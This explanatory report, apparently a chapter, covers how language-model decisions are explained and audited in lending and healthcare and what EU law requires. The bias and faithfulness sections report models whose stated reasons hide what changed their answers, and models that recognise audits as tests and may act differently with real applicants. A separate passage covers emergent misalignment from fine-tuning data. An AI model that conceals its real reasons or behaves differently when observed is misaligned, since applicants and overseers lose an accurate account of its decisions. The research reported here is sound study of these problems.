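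The scores also depended on how the risks were grouped under headings. Under Wells Fargo's own seven headings, credit risks contributed 2.16, slightly less than economic and market risks. When Chen and Guo sorted the same risks under six standard headings, part of the mortgage section moved into credit risk, which rose to 3.18 and became the largest item. The 95% confidence intervals were only about 0.1 wide in both cases because they cover GPT-5.2's variation between runs but not the choice of headings.

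For the shoe company Crocs, the previous year's report served as the baseline instead of an empty text, so the scores explain what changed. Financial and accounting risks contributed 2.80 and company strategy 1.84, which fits the fact that Crocs had borrowed to pay for an acquisition. Economic risks contributed −0.70 as the effects of the pandemic eased. With an empty baseline, the scores would have shown which risks were largest in absolute terms.

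Removing the top-scored headings changed the model's score much more than removing the lowest-scored ones, so the attributions captured some of what affects GPT-5.2's score. Chen and Guo also prove that if including a piece of text never lowers the score, whatever the rest of the text is, its Shapley value can't be negative. But an input whose Shapley value isn't negative can still lower the score in some cases, as the two loan models with identical Shapley values showed for income.

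### Changing one detail to look for bias

Audits for bias mostly skip attribution and change the input directly. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated this for seven language models, using 2,500 synthetic loan applications for the lending test. A language model reads a few applications and proposes details that might affect decisions. The software then writes two versions of each application, with and without a given detail, and compares the decisions. The effect is

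Δ = share approved with the detail − share approved without it.

Only pairs with different decisions affect Δ, and a statistical test checks whether significantly more of them go one way than the other. The software also checks whether the model's written reasoning gives the detail as a reason. If it does in more than 30% of the changed decisions, the detail doesn't count as a hidden bias.

Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence linked them to a minority religion. In one pair, it called the applicant's debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern in the version it refused, but wrote that creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio in the version it approved. It cited religion as a reason in only 12.4% of the changed decisions.

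That percentage could understate how often the model mentioned religion when it affected a decision, because some borderline decisions might change after any small edit. Suppose 193 decisions changed in favour of the minority applicants and 100 changed against them, a net gain of 93, or 3.7% of 2,500. If 200 of these 293 changes had nothing to do with religion, accurate reasoning would not mention it in those cases. The 36 mentions would then amount to 39% of the 93 changes that religion caused, above the 30% limit. These invented counts show why the net effect on approvals is more reliable evidence than the rate of mentions. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean any systematic shift, whether or not it is unfair.

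Other audits find much less disparity. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five models about hiring, lending and medical triage, changing only the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after they corrected for the number of tests. They also planted disparities of known size and detected them, so the null result wasn't simply due to an insensitive method. The order of the candidates had as large an effect as any demographic difference they measured.

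The two results are compatible, because a name is a weaker and more ambiguous signal than a sentence about religion. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study by Tonneau and colleagues with 14.8 million prompts, in which different signals for the same group changed the models' answers in only partly overlapping ways. The size and direction of a bias could depend on the signal, so a lender that has tested only names can't claim that ethnicity doesn't affect its model's decisions. Vohra and Ravikiran also found that models nearly always recognised a transparent audit as a test, so they might treat real applicants differently.

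An audit can also miss a bias if it records only approvals and refusals. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) uses a design that avoids this for mortgages. It forces the model to choose between two letters, A for approval and B for denial, and records the margin

M = logit(A) − logit(B).

The audit compares the decisions and margins for Black and White applicants with similar credit scores. An applicant whose margin falls from 3 to 1 is still approved, but the same drop could change the decision for an applicant with a smaller margin.

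Explanations of individual decisions are poorly suited to finding such effects. A shift of 3.7 points is an average over thousands of applications, and religion makes no difference to the decision in most of them. An applicant's attribution score for religion could correctly be near zero even if the lender's model treats applicants of that religion differently on average.

### How staff and applicants respond

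Tests with people are much rarer than tests with models. In interviews by Evite and colleagues, one data scientist said that co-workers couldn't read charts of Shapley values because they were used to regression coefficients, which give each feature one fixed effect. The data scientist sorted the features by hand into those that steadily raised the score, those that steadily lowered it, and those with a more complex effect. The co-workers could follow this, but the last category leaves out most of what distinguishes a complex model from a regression.

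Evite and colleagues contrast this with a 2025 study by Sabharwal and colleagues in which SHAP increased finance managers' trust. More trust is an improvement only if the model is reliable, and interviews with professionals can't measure how well explanations help people catch mistakes. A better test would give loan officers a set of files that includes some of the model's mistakes, show explanations to a random half of the officers, and count how many wrong and how many correct refusals each half overturns. For applicants, a researcher could plant an error in a file and measure how often people find it using the explanation.

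### From scores to reasons

Suppose the lender in our example has correctly calculated the applicant's Shapley values as 0.367 for the late payments, 0.217 for the income and 0.017 for the house moves. It now has to write down why it refused her. The order in which the scores rank the reasons depends on choices the lender made earlier.

One choice is how to group the features. Suppose one late payment always changes the probability of refusal half as much as two do. If the lender's software treats the two late payments as separate features, each scores 0.183, and low income becomes the top reason, even though the model and the applicant are the same. The lender can add the two scores together, as the study of translators did when several columns recorded one fact, such as home ownership. But adding scores doesn't always give the same result as treating the features as one. The separate scores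 for income and house moves add up to 0.233, while the two score 0.25 as a single feature.

Grouping features can also hide the real reason for a refusal or suggest a false one. If the lender combines income and house moves under "financial stability", the applicant may think her moves counted heavily against her, even though she would have been refused without them.

As we saw with income, the baseline can remove a reason altogether. A natural choice is to compare the applicant with someone the lender approved, but the lender approves anyone with a probability of refusal of 0.50 or less, and that includes very different people:

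| Approved reference applicant (no house moves) | Late payments | Income | House moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| No late payments, earns 3,500 euros | 0.367 | 0.217 | 0.017 |
| Two late payments, earns 3,500 euros | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| No late payments, earns 2,100 euros | 0.45 | 0 | 0.05 |

A lender that picked the reference applicant after seeing the case could therefore choose which of the two main reasons to leave out of the letter. Setting the same baseline for everyone in advance is better, perhaps by averaging over a large sample of approved applicants, but someone still has to decide which applicants to include.

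The lender also has to decide how many reasons to give. The house moves account for only 3% of the gap between the applicant and the first reference applicant, so leaving them out seems right. The other two reasons should stay, because changing either fact would have got her the loan.

Finally, the wording of a refusal letter can be too vague or imply more than the scores support. An applicant can check "two late payments in the past year" but not "poor credit history". "Your income is too low to afford this loan" implies that the lender compared her income with the repayments, which the model may never have done. A language model drafting the letter could easily add such phrases, because refusal letters usually contain them.

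A more accurate letter would be: "We refused your application mainly because of two late payments in the past year. Your monthly income of 2,100 euros also counted against you. We compared you with an applicant who had no late payments, earned 3,500 euros a month and had not moved house." The last sentence is unusual, but without it the applicant can't tell why the late payments come first.

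## What have tests in healthcare found?

Clinical notes, unlike most tables of loan data, often record decisions that have already been made. A model given these notes can therefore appear to predict a decision that is already stated in them. Attribution helps developers catch such shortcuts because they can look for suspicious words across thousands of notes. There is much less evidence that explanations help a doctor judge a model's answer about an individual patient.

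### Shortcuts in clinical notes

Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, trained a small language model to predict whether patients would go home the day after planned spine surgery. They used 1,956 cases from one medical centre, of which 438 ended in next-day discharge. They filtered the notes by date so that the model couldn't read about the discharge itself, but SHAP scores still ranked "discharge" and its abbreviation "dc" among the words that most raised the predicted probability. Surgeons often write on the day of the operation that they expect a patient to leave the next day.

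The researchers then masked words in the training notes that had high SHAP scores and were on a list of discharge-related terms, and retrained the model. For example, they masked "tomorrow" in "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled". The new model's probabilities were more cautious and closer to the actual discharge rates, but it found fewer next-day discharges. It did not consistently get better at telling the two groups of patients apart.

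The date filter may have created part of the shortcut. For patients who went home the next day, the notes came from the day before discharge. For patients who stayed longer, Cho and colleagues dropped all notes from the day before discharge onwards. Phrases such as "home tomorrow" were therefore more likely to remain in the first group's notes. SHAP could identify the words but not why they were informative. The audit also couldn't remove a shortcut missing from the list, such as one surgeon's habitual phrasing.

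Whether these words are a shortcut depends on how the hospital uses the model. The surgeon's expectation is useful for planning beds, but a model meant to help the surgeon decide would only repeat the surgeon's own opinion if it relied on "home tomorrow".

Developers should also check attribution scores before acting on them. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) studies shortcuts in intensive care notes, and scores concepts inside the model instead of words. For 30 documents with about 180 concepts each, it compared the estimated effect of each concept with the change in output after removing that concept. The average error was 38% of the average effect. That may be good enough for choosing which concepts to investigate, but it is too rough for claiming that a concept accounted for a certain share of a prediction.

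*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) used emergency triage cases written for the study, so the researchers knew which sentences should matter. The cases contained danger signs as well as alarming details that were clinically irrelevant. About 55% of the words that leave-one-out ranked highest were in the danger-sign sentences, compared with 50% to 52% for LIME, 48% to 49% for SHAP and 33% for a random ranking. The irrelevant details received 12% to 19% of the top-ranked words, less than the 25% expected by chance. All three methods did better than random, but roughly half of the words they highlighted were outside the sentences a triage nurse would need. These figures cover only cases the model classified correctly, so they don't show which words the methods highlight when an alarming detail has misled the model.

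### Text that supports a medical code

Hospitals translate patients' records into standard ICD codes for diagnoses and procedures, which they use for billing and auditing. A professional coder can mark the text that justifies each code, so researchers can compare a model's highlights with the coder's. In *The Anatomy of Evidence* (2025), the best model highlighted at least one correct token in roughly 80% of test cases, though exact matches were much rarer. The one-token standard is lenient, because highlighting only "chronic" in "chronic kidney disease" would meet it.

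The score also depends on how thoroughly people marked the text. Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, point out that an existing dataset usually has one marked passage per code. If the coder marked "diabetes" and the model highlights the patient's insulin, the model loses credit even though insulin is also good evidence for the code. To address this, medical professionals marked 150 discharge summaries more fully for the study, with an average of 36 passages supporting 15 codes in each summary.

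Li and colleagues found that passages picked by Gemini 2 Flash agreed well with those picked by people. Gemini was given a code it hadn't assigned and searched the record for text to support it. The passages would help a coder check the code, but they aren't evidence of how the coding model chose it. Li and colleagues then used Gemini's passages to train coding models to highlight similar text. This training makes the highlights more plausible, but they don't necessarily reflect the model's reasons for choosing a code more faithfully.

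Some codes may have no supporting text to highlight. *From Documents to Spans* (2026) found supporting passages for 78.2% of the code assignments in MIMIC-IV, a large collection of hospital records, and none for 20.6%. The coder may have relied on another document, the code may be wrong, or the paper's software may have missed the passage. A tool that displays attention weights will highlight something even in these cases, so a coding tool should be able to report that it found no evidence.

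### Giving the model its rules

A hospital can also write the rules itself and have the model apply them, instead of extracting rules from the model. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (2026) describes a language model that first worked from a list of danger signs. When the researchers replaced the list with structured rules based on their clinicians' decision tree, recall (the share of emergencies the model caught) rose from 0.565 to 0.837. The F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of alarms that were genuine), rose only from 0.606 to 0.689, which implies that precision fell from about 65% to 59%. This may well be acceptable in triage, where a missed emergency is usually worse than a false alarm.

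TRACE, a version designed for auditing, had a recall of 0.810 and an F1 score of 0.702. The confidence intervals of the two versions overlap, so the researchers found no measurable loss of quality, but the intervals are wide enough that recall could have fallen by several percentage points. The result is still encouraging for hospitals whose staff can write down the rules they want the model to follow.

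### Removing one patient fact at a time

For cases without such rules, a doctor may have only the model's own explanation of its decision. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to test these explanations and applies it to 30 medical licensing exam questions, each describing a patient.

A second language model, GPT-4o, lists the facts in the question, such as the patient's vital signs. For each fact, it then rewrites the question so that a reader can no longer determine that fact, and leaves the rest unchanged. The model under test answers each version 50 times and gives its reasons. A question with ten facts has 11 versions, the original and ten rewrites, and so takes 550 answers.

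The effect of a fact is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answers without it and the answers with it:

effect = Σ p′(*y*) · log [ p′(*y*) / p(*y*) ], summed over the possible answers *y*,

where p(*y*) is the probability of answer *y* for the original question and p′(*y*) is its probability after the fact is gone. If the answers don't change, the effect is zero. If they shift from a 90:10 split between two options to 77:23, the effect is about 0.07, and if they shift to 60:40, it is about 0.31.

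Matton and colleagues then measure how often the explanations cite each fact as a reason. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these citation rates and the facts' effects on the answers. It is close to 1 if the language model mostly cites the facts that changed its answers and leaves out the ones that didn't. Fifty answers give a noisy estimate and each question contains few facts, so the researchers use a statistical model to pool information from similar facts across all the questions.

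Tests that remove facts are easier to interpret here than tests that change them. If GPT-4o changed a measure of heart function from 30 to 35, even a cardiologist might not know whether the answer should change.

One question concerns a 19-year-old woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice, appears to have anorexia and refuses treatment. The model has to choose the best long-term care. These are some of the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

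| Fact removed | Effect on the answers | Share of explanations that cite it |
|---|---|---|
| Mental status on arrival ("alert and oriented") | 0.32 | 0% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |

The faithfulness score across all the facts in this question was −0.27. A doctor who used the explanation to check the answer would look again at the blood pressure and pulse, even though the answer depended much more on the patient being alert.

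On the 30 questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50 for faithfulness, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. Each score has a margin of about ±0.3, which is too wide to tell which model was the most faithful. On a separate set of questions about social bias, the same models scored 0.75, 0.56 and 0.62.

Like leave-one-out, the method can mislead when facts overlap. The patient's collapse, low blood pressure and slow pulse overlap, so an explanation that cites one of them could wrongly count as unfaithful. Matton and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest removing several facts at once. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, so the method is more useful today than their scores.

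### Do the cited sources support the answer?

A doctor can check a citation without access to the model. SourceCheckup, published in a journal in 2025, automates this check by testing whether the sources cited in a medical answer support its statements. According to an article by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), an early version of the study tested GPT-4 with document retrieval and found that 30% of statements had no support in the sources and nearly half of the answers were not fully supported.

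These two figures imply that the unsupported statements were concentrated in some answers. If they had been spread at random, 51% of answers with two statements and 83% of answers with five would have contained at least one. A doctor who finds one unsupported statement should therefore probably be more suspicious of the rest of that answer. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may do better.

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates three checks: whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation. SourceCheckup addresses the first two. The third is separate because a real study of adults might support a statement about a drug's dose but still be a poor basis for treating a child.

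Chanda, Wies and colleagues built CORA, an assistant that retrieves guidelines, textbooks and case reports on skin disease before it answers (*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 2026). Three physicians each judged whether the sources CORA cited supported its answers to 192 questions. They considered 60.6% of the sources supportive, and 80.2% of the answers had at least one supportive source. CORA was right 92.9% of the time when it had such a source and 65.8% when it didn't.

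Checking the sources is therefore worthwhile, but even when a source supports CORA's answer, the model might have given the same answer without it.

### Tracing bad medical answers to training data

Influence functions and related methods could in principle trace a wrong answer to the medical texts that influenced it, but most of the evidence comes from models that researchers damaged on purpose. Kowal and colleagues, for example, reduced a model's unwanted traits by removing high-scoring examples from datasets that included wrong medical advice.

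*TAME* (2026) applies attribution to individual tokens in fine-tuning data to investigate what causes emergent misalignment, in which training on bad answers in one field makes a model behave badly in others. The study scored 409,330 tokens of training answers for a Llama model and found that 5% of the tokens accounted for 32% of the total attribution.

Medical terms made up 2.9% of the tokens but received only 0.44% of the attribution in the top percentile. For words that expressed unwarranted certainty, the share of attribution was 2.4 times the share of tokens. Masking the top-scored 40% of tokens reduced the rate of misaligned answers by a factor of 23 in Llama and 36 in a Qwen model.

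A hospital that screens its fine-tuning data only for factual errors could therefore miss text whose tone does harm. However, the experiment concerned general misbehaviour, and the medical content of the training text may matter much more when a model gives the wrong dose of a drug. Masking 40% of the tokens is also drastic and doesn't identify a few harmful sentences. There seems to be no published case of a hospital tracing a deployed language model's error about a patient to specific training records.

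### Do explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice?

Even experienced doctors often follow wrong advice from a computer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced.

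A randomised trial by Jabbour and colleagues, published in *JAMA* in 2023, tested whether explanations reduce the harm from biased model advice. Hospital clinicians diagnosed written cases of acute respiratory failure with help from a model that analysed chest X-rays. The explanations were heat maps showing which parts of the image had influenced the model. Systematically biased advice lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. A heat map can show that the heart influenced the model's output, but not what the model inferred from it, so explanations in words might work better.

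Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested written explanations. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups, and each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases. One group worked without AI. GPT-4 gave the second group a diagnosis with little or no explanation, the third a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, and the fourth a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

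Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only the diagnosis. But GPT-4 itself was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 75% when it gave only a diagnosis, so part of the advantage may come from better advice. The table shows how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched GPT-4's:

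| What radiologists saw | Diagnosis and explanation right | Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | Diagnosis and explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, little or no explanation | 90.1% | 81.2% | 30.6% |
| Ranked list of five (first diagnosis) | 87.7% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | 30.4% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists identify errors. The last column supports this only when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the ranked list. When both GPT-4's diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists agreed with the diagnosis just as often whether or not they had seen its reasoning. Faulty reasoning also did not seem to deter them from agreeing when the diagnosis was right. Agreement overstates GPT-4's influence, since some radiologists would have made the same mistake on their own.

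The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained when the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right. It disappeared when they included only cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, though this excluded the cases where the formats differed most. The trial is therefore good evidence that the format matters, but weak evidence that reading the reasoning helps doctors catch mistakes.

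The radiologists found all three formats about equally helpful, although their accuracy differed between formats. This is a reason to be cautious about studies that ask clinicians to rate explanations. In *CHiRPE* (2026), for example, clinicians rated several ways of presenting SHAP scores, from bar charts of words to written summaries. Such ratings can show which format clinicians prefer, but not whether it helps them reject a wrong answer.

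Chanda and colleagues tested citations in a similar way. 46 dermatology physicians answered 16 questions each, saw CORA's answer and sources, and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. Some of the gain could have come from thinking about the question a second time.

| | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
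|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Citations seem to have helped physicians most when CORA was right and misled them most when it was wrong. The bottom row contains only 48 decisions. The researchers also didn't assign supportive citations at random, so physicians who already doubted their own answer may have been more ready to see support for CORA's. Still, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, similarly reports that explanations in general don't consistently reduce over-reliance and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

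### Validation or explanation?

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue that current methods can't reliably explain a decision about an individual patient. They prefer thorough validation, which means testing the model's performance on many patients, including patients from other hospitals. They accept that explanations can help developers find faults in a model.

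The usual reply is that validation measures only average accuracy. If a model is right for 90% of patients, the doctor still has to decide whether this patient is one of the other 10%, and needs a reason to override the model's advice.

The CORA trial partly supports Ghassemi and colleagues. In 219 decisions, either the physician's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both. CORA was right in 171 of them and the physicians' final answers were right in 141, so the physicians would have done better by always deferring to CORA. Spitzer and colleagues likewise found that GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists.

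But results on exam-style questions aren't enough for a hospital to safely adopt a rule of always deferring to the model. The model may do worse on the hospital's own patients, and deferring would do harm in decisions like the 48 where only the physician was right. Validation can also miss the problem that Cho and colleagues found. A model that relies on "home tomorrow" may perform well in every hospital where surgeons write such notes, but fail where they don't.

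A doctor can check a quoted laboratory result against the patient's record, which gives grounds for overriding the model's advice even if the quotation doesn't accurately reflect how the model produced it. A fluent paragraph of reasoning is harder to check, and the radiologists who read one were no better at rejecting wrong diagnoses than those who saw almost no explanation.

These trials used written cases, and Spitzer and colleagues leave tests in routine care to future research. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real consultations, but the trial wasn't designed to test explanations. The researchers trained a classifier to tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't, and it did little better than guessing. They take this as evidence that the doctors weren't simply copying the chatbot's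 assessments, but such a comparison could easily miss a few cases in which a doctor copied a serious mistake. No published study appears to have measured whether a language model's explanations help clinicians catch its errors in routine clinical use.

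## What explanations does European law require?

Three European Union laws can entitle a person to an explanation of a decision that involved a language model: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a directive on consumer credit, and the AI Act. Which of them applies depends largely on how much of the decision a human made, so we consider two versions of our applicant's refusal. In the first, software refuses her because the model assigns refusal a probability above 0.50, and nobody looks at her file. In the second, a loan officer refuses her after reading the model's summary of her file.

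### Fully automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treats this as a ban that applies even if nobody invokes it. The ban does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. A lender that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the applicant ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

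Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't mention explanations. They appear only in recital 71, which is part of the preamble and doesn't create rights by itself. The binding text is Article 15(1)(h), which lets a person ask the controller, the organisation that decides how to use the data, for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a decision covered by Article 22. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the person's own result.

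### When a score is already a decision

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) is better known as the SCHUFA case, after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA gave the woman her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

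The Court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could be left without an explanation, because SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score and the bank generally wouldn't have the information to do so. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the Court accepted the German court's description of how much banks relied on the score, so another lender could still dispute how much it relies on one.

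The same reasoning might cover our second version, in which the loan officer reads a summary. The argument is fairly strong if the summary ends with a recommendation that officers nearly always follow, but weak if it only lists facts. The gap is smaller here than in the SCHUFA case because the lender runs the model itself and has its inputs and outputs.

The Court didn't set a percentage, and officers may agree with the model without being influenced by it. Suppose officers refuse 96 of 100 applicants for whom the summary recommends refusal. If they would have refused 90 of them after reading the file alone, the summary changed few decisions. The lender could measure this by having officers decide a sample of files without summaries. But the Court didn't ask for such a test, so agreement in 96 of 100 cases might be enough to bring the summary under Article 22.

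### The procedure "actually applied"

In Dun & Bradstreet Austria, decided on 27 February 2025, the CJEU explained what Article 15(1)(h) requires. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. An Austrian court had found that Dun & Bradstreet hadn't given the customer meaningful information, and the court responsible for enforcing that ruling asked the CJEU what the company must do in practice.

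The CJEU's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says the controller must describe the procedure and principles actually applied. The customer must be able to understand which of their personal data the controller used, and how. It could be appropriate to tell them how far different data would have changed the result. Just handing over an algorithm isn't enough, because that would be neither concise nor intelligible. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* adds that a detailed description of every step wouldn't be enough either, and says the customer has a genuine right to an explanation.

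Publishing a language model's billions of weights would be the equivalent of handing over the algorithm, and the applicant would learn nothing from them. But the words "actually applied" also seem to rule out a plausible explanation that doesn't match what the model did. The explanation therefore has to be faithful as well as readable, although the Court didn't say how to test this.

A lender can meet much of this requirement without understanding the inside of its model. It knows which documents it put in the prompt, what instructions it gave, what the model returned and where the threshold lies. It can also find out what different data would have done by querying the model. For our applicant, it could write:

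"We gave a language model your application and asked for the probability that we should refuse it. The answer was 80%, and we refuse any application above 50%. Without the two late payments, the probability would have been 40%. With a monthly income of 3,500 euros, it would have been 50%. Either change would have led to approval. If you had not moved house, the probability would still have been 80%."

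Every sentence here reports a setting or a query, so the applicant, an authority or a court can check it. Counterfactuals the lender has tested on the model itself therefore match the Court's wording most closely.

The other methods fit less well:

- Shapley values give some indication of which data mattered, but not of what different data would have done.
- A surrogate rule is concise, but it only approximates the procedure that the lender applied.
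- A self-explanation is the riskiest choice, because it may leave out whatever changed the answer.
- Training-data attribution answers a different question. Article 15(1)(h) concerns the use of the applicant's own data, and the old loan files are about other people.

An applicant may ask for an explanation months after the refusal, when the lender has moved to a newer model. An explanation based on the new model would describe a procedure the lender did not use in her case. The lender should therefore store the prompt, the model version and the output, and preferably run a few counterfactual queries on the day it refuses her. This is especially important with a hosted model, because the provider can withdraw the old version.

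### Trade secrets

A controller can't refuse to explain just by citing trade secrets, as SCHUFA did. Under the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, it has to give the allegedly protected information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also ruled out national laws that generally deny access when it would compromise a trade secret.

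A lender would struggle to argue that disclosing three tested counterfactuals would reveal its model. The argument would be more convincing for its full instructions or the weights of a fine-tuned model. Even so, giving protected material to an authority could lead to better evidence than the applicant could gather herself, because the authority can have experts test the model on other files. But the authority can't get from the lender what the lender doesn't have, such as the weights of a hosted model.

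### Consumer credit from November 2026

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* on consumer credit is broader. Under Article 18(8), the right arises whenever the assessment of creditworthiness "involves" automated processing of personal data. It therefore covers the second version of our refusal as well as the first, however closely the loan officer followed the summary. Member states must apply their national versions of the directive from 20 November 2026.

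In *Consumer rights in the creditworthiness assessment by automated data processing*, Guillem Izquierdo lists three safeguards. The consumer can obtain a clear and comprehensible explanation, express a point of view, and request a review of the assessment and its outcome. The lender must provide these safeguards itself, even if another company built the model.

The explanation must cover the assessment of creditworthiness, including the logic and risks of the automated processing. An explanation of the model alone would therefore be incomplete when an officer made the decision. If the file records two payments that arrived three days late and the model summarises them as "a history of missed payments", attribution scores could show which lines of the file led to that phrase, but not whether it affected the officer's decision. A better explanation would show the applicant the summary, link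 each statement in it to its source in the file, and include the officer's reasons.

The lender's duty to explain "risks" is less clear. One sensible reading is that the lender should disclose known weaknesses, such as how often the model's summaries leave out facts that favour the applicant. A tested counterfactual doesn't cover these weaknesses, so the letter above would need an extra paragraph.

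An explanation can also reveal that the lender used information it shouldn't have. According to the European Parliament's summary of the directive, the assessment must be based on relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. It must not include special categories of data, such as health or religion, and social networks don't count as an external source. Our applicant could argue that her house moves aren't a financial circumstance, but only if she learns that the lender considered them.

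This is more pressing for language models than for scorecards, because a scorecard uses a fixed list of fields, whereas a prompt may contain months of bank statements, including payments to a clinic or a church. Rerunning the model without those lines would show whether they affected this refusal, but removing them before the model reads any file is safer.

The directive protects only consumers, so a company that borrows money can't use it. Arroyo Amayuelas (2025), in *Automated processing of data in the granting of credits*, argues that even for consumers, the directive needs the GDPR and the AI Act to complement it.

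### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act places the duty to explain on the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. In our case this is the lender, not the company that developed the model. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the duty applies only when the deployer based the decision on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, other than systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

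Annex III includes systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of individuals, except those used to detect fraud. "On the basis of" is a weaker condition than "based solely on", so the right can cover a refusal by a loan officer who read the model's summary. The Act exempts some systems that only perform preparatory tasks from the high-risk rules, but not systems that profile people. The lender probably can't use this exemption, because producing a summary that assesses how reliable an applicant is with money is likely to count as profiling.

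The deployer has to explain the role of the AI system in the procedure and the "main elements" of the decision. Explaining the system's role mostly requires good records, since no attribution method can show, for example, that the model summarised 40 pages and the officer read only the summary and the income statement.

The main elements of the decision depend on who made it. If the decision was fully automated, tested counterfactuals or Shapley values could identify them. If an officer decided using the model's summary, they are the officer's reasons, and scores computed on the model would describe only the summary. Article 86 doesn't mention the model's logic, so a lender could probably comply without explaining how the model reached its output, provided that it gives the real grounds for the refusal.

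Article 86 applies only to the extent that no other EU law already provides the same right, so it may add little for ordinary consumer loans once the credit directive applies. It could matter more when an insurer's employee uses a model's assessment to price a health policy, or when a self-employed person is refused a business loan, because the credit directive covers neither.

### When does Article 86 take effect?

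The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many rules on high-risk systems, but the date for Article 86 is unclear. The Omnibus delayed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amended Article 113, which sets the dates, doesn't list it among the exceptions. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the general date of 2 August 2026 still applies, so applicants would have had the right to an explanation since then.

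Applying Article 86 from the earlier date is difficult because it covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines what counts as high-risk, is in the postponed Section 1. One argument for the earlier date is that Article 86 refers to the list in Annex III, which already exists. But the later date fits the surrounding duties better. The lender's duty to tell people that it uses such a system and the developer's duty to make the system's output interpretable for the lender are also postponed. If Article 86 applied now, the applicant could demand an explanation of a system that the lender needn't tell her about.

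Article 111(2) is a more serious obstacle. It exempts operators of high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before Chapter III's start date, unless the systems' design changes significantly from that date on. SRD Rechtsanwälte take the date for Annex III systems to be 2 December 2027. Systems that refuse applicants today were in service before then, so today's lenders may have no obligations under Article 86, even if it is formally in force.

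A court could still limit this exemption. The main reason the Omnibus gives for it is to let companies keep selling an unchanged design without new certification, and a lender can explain a refusal without redesigning anything. But the wording of Article 111(2) covers the whole Act, not just its technical requirements. No court appears to have decided the point, so applicants can't safely rely on Article 86 before 2 December 2027. After that date, Article 86 would clearly cover new systems and those whose design has changed significantly. Lenders often replace their language models with newer ones, which could well count as a significant design change, so the exemption may not last long in practice.

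| Right | Fully automated refusal | Officer refuses after reading a summary | What the lender must explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h), in force | Yes | Only if the summary largely determines the outcome | The procedure actually applied to the applicant's data |
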